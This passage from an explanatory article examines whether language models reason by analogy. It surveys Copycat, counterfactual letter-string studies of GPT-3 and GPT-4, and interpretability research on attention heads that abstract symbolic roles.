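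Copycat, a computer program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, uses a different process. It solves puzzles such as "If a b c changes to a b d, what does i j k change to?" Many small pieces of code run in a partly random order, and each looks for one bit of structure, such as the fact that j follows i, or a possible match between c and k because both come last. A network of concepts, including "successor", "last" and "opposite", directs the search towards ideas that have already proved useful. As the pieces of structure begin to fit together, the program makes its choices less randomly.

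Gentner's theory starts from a description of each case, whereas Copycat builds and revises its descriptions while it looks for a mapping. This matters when the obvious mapping fails, as it does for the target "x y z", whose last letter has no successor. Copycat may describe the change as "replace the last letter with d" and answer "x y d". Or it may match a, the first letter of the alphabet, with z, the last, then swap "last" for "first" and "successor" for "predecessor", and answer "w y z". Psychologists call this kind of revision re-representation.

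### What the errors reveal

A puzzle in the ordinary alphabet cannot distinguish mapping from recall, because "a b c" and "a b d" are familiar strings. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore shuffled the alphabet. Their version begins x y l k w b f z. A tester could give a model this list, explain that "x y l" becomes "x y k", and ask what "k w b" becomes.

| Answer | Process that would produce it |
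|---|---|
| k w f | Find that the last letter moved one place along the list, and move b one place along the same list |
| k w c | Get the idea of "next letter", but take the next letter from the ordinary alphabet |
| k w a | Read the change from l to k as one step back in the ordinary alphabet, and move b one step back |
| k w k | Replace the last letter with k, as in the source |
| k w z | Find the right relation, but miscount by one place |

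The answers "k w c" and "k w f" would both count as attempts at the next letter, but only the second uses the alphabet in the prompt. The answer "k w k" follows a valid but less abstract rule, much like Copycat's "x y d". The answer "k w z" is weak evidence against the intended mechanism, since a person who fully understood the puzzle could make the same slip. A score that marks all four answers as wrong discards this information.

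One correct answer could be luck, so the tester should repeat the puzzle with f and z swapped in the list. A model that uses the list should now answer "k w z".

Some puzzles in a made-up alphabet don't require mapping. In Hodel and West's alphabet, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l k w", then "t n j r" becomes "t n j r q". That answer appears unbroken in the full alphabet, so a model's induction heads could copy it from the prompt. Hodel and West made copying harder by skipping a letter, so that "x y l k" becomes "x y l k b" and "t n j r" becomes "t n j r a".

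### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) made the best-known claim that a language model reasons by analogy, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of problem: grids of digits with one cell missing, letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, word pairs, and Gentner's stories. The people were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, except on the word pairs. They did not train GPT-3 on the tasks.

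GPT-3 did better than the students on the grids and the letter strings. On the letter strings, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so it would be right about 64% of the time on problems that half the students solved. It did worse on the stories, and when the source and target had different characters and objects, its preference for the causally matching story could have been due to chance. Webb and colleagues also found that the types of letter-string problem that were harder for the students tended to be harder for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies across types.

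Finding the same problems hard as people do is better evidence about a model's mechanism than matching their average score, but the similarity could also come from the model's training text. Hodel and West suggest that people publish fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so a model that depends on its training text would struggle with the same problems. Webb and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 used a mapping process like the one in theories of human analogy.

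Hodel and West then tested GPT-3 and 121 students on puzzles with both the shuffled alphabet and the skipped letter. The students did about as well as before. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle. On the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, it did about as well as in the original study. Both need only letters already in the string.

Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger study with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. In the simplest puzzles, where the source and target differ only in their letters, people were about equally accurate across alphabets, while all three models became less accurate, most sharply with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

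They argue that a robust reasoner should do about equally well on both versions of a task. This standard is too strict if it treats every decline as a sign of the wrong mechanism. People's accuracy also dropped substantially when the puzzles combined symbols with a further change, such as a reversed target, and few would conclude from this that people had been reciting answers before.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributing the failures to difficulty with counting. To solve a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models of the time were bad at this. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Of the errors GPT-4 still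 made with code, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, as "k w k" does, compared with 39% of the errors made by people in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in written reasoning as well as counting. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could reason in writing first, and usually did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the reasoning. Testing a version that could reason but not run code would separate these effects, as would a prompt that listed each letter with its number.

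Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could name the letter before or after a given one in each shuffled alphabet, and they usually could. That weakens the counting explanation for the simplest puzzles, which move a letter by one place. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because a solver has to look up at least two letters, one to identify the relation and one to apply it. If each lookup independently succeeds 90% of the time, two lookups will both succeed only 81% of the time.

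Using code also makes the results harder to interpret. Once the program replaces letters with their positions in the shuffled alphabet, the change from "x y l" to "x y k" becomes 1 2 3 to 1 2 4, and the target becomes 4 5 6. The shuffled alphabet was meant to remove familiar sequences, and the conversion reintroduces one. GPT-4 chose this useful re-representation by itself, but its success afterwards does not show whether it mapped a relation or completed a well-known number pattern.

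Counting is a less natural explanation for the results on the grids. In the original grids the missing cell was always the last, so the answer was simply the next thing to write. Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random cell:

| Solver | Gap in the last cell | Gap in a random cell | Digits replaced by symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
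| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 could locate the gap in a simple grid whichever of the nine positions it was in, so it hadn't misread the format. The models coped well with unfamiliar symbols, which counts against their having memorised particular grids. They seem to have been good at continuing a pattern but much worse at filling a gap in one. A person who represents the relations between rows can use them in either direction.

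GPT-4 was also sensitive to the order of the stories. In data from Webb and colleagues' original study, it chose correctly on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 11 of 18 when it came second. The relations are the same in both orders, so something other than structure mapping affected at least some of the choices.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2022 to early 2024, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately excluded models trained to reason at length. Current models routinely write long chains of reasoning and run code before they answer, so GPT-4's low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A high score on the same puzzles would still not show which mechanism produced it, as the use of code illustrates. Research in 2025 and 2026 has studied the mechanism by examining activations, mostly in openly available models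 and in small models trained for the purpose.

### Three kinds of attention head

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple task in which each example has three words and follows one of two rules, ABA or ABB. Given "lamp fig lamp", "rope tin rope" and "salt oak", the model should answer "salt". The researchers used random tokens, so no association between the words could supply the answer. Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time after two examples.

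They propose that the model works in three stages:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, look back from the third word of each example to the matching word. They pick up that word's position and not its identity, which turns "lamp" into something like "same as the first".
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, look at the ends of the completed examples and predict that "same as the first" comes next.
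3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, look for the word with that role in the unfinished example and fetch "salt".

An ordinary induction head would help little here because "oak" has not appeared before. Yang and colleagues found that the heads with high scores for symbolic induction were mostly not the ones that continue repeated sequences (the correlation was 0.11).

The main evidence comes from activation patching with matched prompts. The second prompt follows the ABB rule: "fig lamp lamp", "tin rope rope", "oak salt". The third word of each example is the same as in the first prompt, and so is the correct answer, "salt". The experimenters copied a head's output at those third words from the second prompt into the first. This should have no effect if the head carries only the word, but if it carries the word's role, the model should apply ABB to "salt oak" and answer "oak".

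To find symbolic induction heads, they made the same swap at the end of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule fixed and reversed the last two words, so that a head would change the answer if it carried the word itself but not if it carried only the role. Each test picked out a small share of the model's 5,120 heads, and the three groups hardly overlapped. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. To do as much damage with random heads, or with low-scoring heads in the same layers, the experimenters had to disable almost all of them.

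The activations support the same account. A linear probe trained on the outputs of the first two types of head distinguished the two roles with about 98% accuracy on words that were not in its training data. The outputs still contained some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. The outputs matched the predicted pattern for abstract roles better when the model answered correctly than when it made a mistake. For symbol abstraction heads this difference was small (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.47), which may mean that many errors arise at a later stage.

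Yang and colleagues repeated the patching tests on 12 other models. They found all three types of head in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, which solved the task almost perfectly after ten examples. GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. This pattern fits the theory. However, GPT-2 small had no significant abstraction heads, yet some of its heads passed the tests for the second and third types. Passing the test for symbolic induction therefore doesn't establish that a head receives its information from abstraction heads. An experimenter could test that link by changing the output of the abstraction heads and checking whether the output of the symbolic induction heads changes to match.

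There is strong evidence that Llama-3.1 70B uses something close to the intended mechanism for this task. The model represents a relation (the third word repeats the first), applies it to new words and infers the missing one. Recall and surface matching can't fully explain the results, because the words were random and interventions that copied only the role changed the answer as predicted.

### Other ways to solve the same task

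Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. They kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the activations. Later layers then rotated those parts, depending on the rule, to put the right word where the output step would read it. Taylor Webb also worked on the GPT-3 study and Yang and colleagues' study, so all three sets of results come from closely connected groups.

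A model can therefore abstract the rule in the same way but apply it differently. The difference probably doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a system maps relations, because both versions represent the roles and fill them with new words. It would matter to an engineer who planned to control the system by disabling its retrieval heads.

Other models learned to solve the task without abstract roles. Li and Webb tested for these roles by subtracting the average activation for one role at the third word of the example and adding the average for the other. They then measured the flip rate, which is how often this change makes the model give the answer that the opposite rule requires. When any word could take either role in training, the flip rate was 98%. When every word always had the same role, it fell to almost zero, although accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed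 close to 100%. The models could apparently succeed by learning which words usually go with which role.

Reversing those associations at test time exposed the shortcut. With a vocabulary of 100 words, models trained on fixed roles failed, while models trained on free roles did well. Models with much larger vocabularies passed even after training on fixed roles. More varied rules also helped. With 100 words and two rules, the models solved new problems but had a flip rate of only 5%. The flip rate rose to 95% with ten rules.

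The mechanism could also change during training without a change in accuracy. Some models with small vocabularies reached high accuracy while their flip rate was still low, and the flip rate rose sharply only after much more training.

Li and Webb's most surprising result came from a network without attention, which receives all the words at once and passes them through ordinary layers. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs. A high flip rate is therefore evidence that a network holds the role in a form that an experimenter can swap, but not that it has the three kinds of attention head that Yang and colleagues describe. How a network without attention uses that information is still unknown.

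### Beyond repeated words

The ABA task is a very small analogy. It has one relation, sameness, and the examples all have the same layout, so the model never has to work out which parts correspond. It also leaves out the causal links between relations in Gentner's stories and the revision Copycat needs for "x y z".

Yang and colleagues extended their tests to two richer tasks, using Llama-3.1 70B. One used letter strings in which the last letter moved forward or the first moved back. The other used pairs of synonyms or antonyms, such as "rich" and "poor", followed by "fearful" and "brave", and then "energetic". They again found heads of the three types in early, middle and late layers, but these were often different heads. For the word pairs, symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for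 the other. They interpret this as one strategy with specialised parts. It could also mean that the model has learned a separate routine for each relation, with some shared machinery for fetching words.

The letter strings also needed an extra step. The model can't turn "w x y" into "w x z" just by fetching a letter from the prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain z. Patching suggested that the retrieval heads fetch y and that later feed-forward layers change it to z. These puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, so those layers may only be supplying a fact from training, that z follows y. In the made-up alphabet, the same process would turn "k w b" into "k w c". The experiment is good evidence that the model identifies which letter to change and in which direction, but it does not show that the model can take the alphabet's order from the prompt.

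*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to Gentner's account. Its artificial task requires the model to carry a whole pattern of relations from one set of objects to another. This ability appeared later in training than memorisation and depended more on the training conditions. According to the study, the model first arranges the two sets so that corresponding relations have similar geometry in its activations, then applies a mapping from one set to the other. Pretrained language models had similar patterns across their layers, although the study calls for stronger causal tests of this explanation.

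A tester could build such a causal test by combining the made-up alphabet with Yang and colleagues' patching. In the list x y l k w b f z, "x y l" becomes "x y k" by moving the last letter forward, while "x y w" becomes "x y k" by moving it back. The tester would give the model the forward example and the puzzle "k w b", then overwrite the activations at the last letter of "x y k" with those from the backward example. If the activations carry only the letter, the answer should remain "k w f". If they carry the relation, and the model applies it using the list, the answer should become "k w w".

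The tester could then take the backward example from a prompt with a different made-up alphabet. An answer of "k w w" would now mean that the relation had transferred between alphabets without the original letters. The tester could also reverse the target, so that "b w k" has to become "f w k". The model would then have to find the corresponding letter by its place in the sequence, which would begin to test the kind of revision that Copycat was built to perform.
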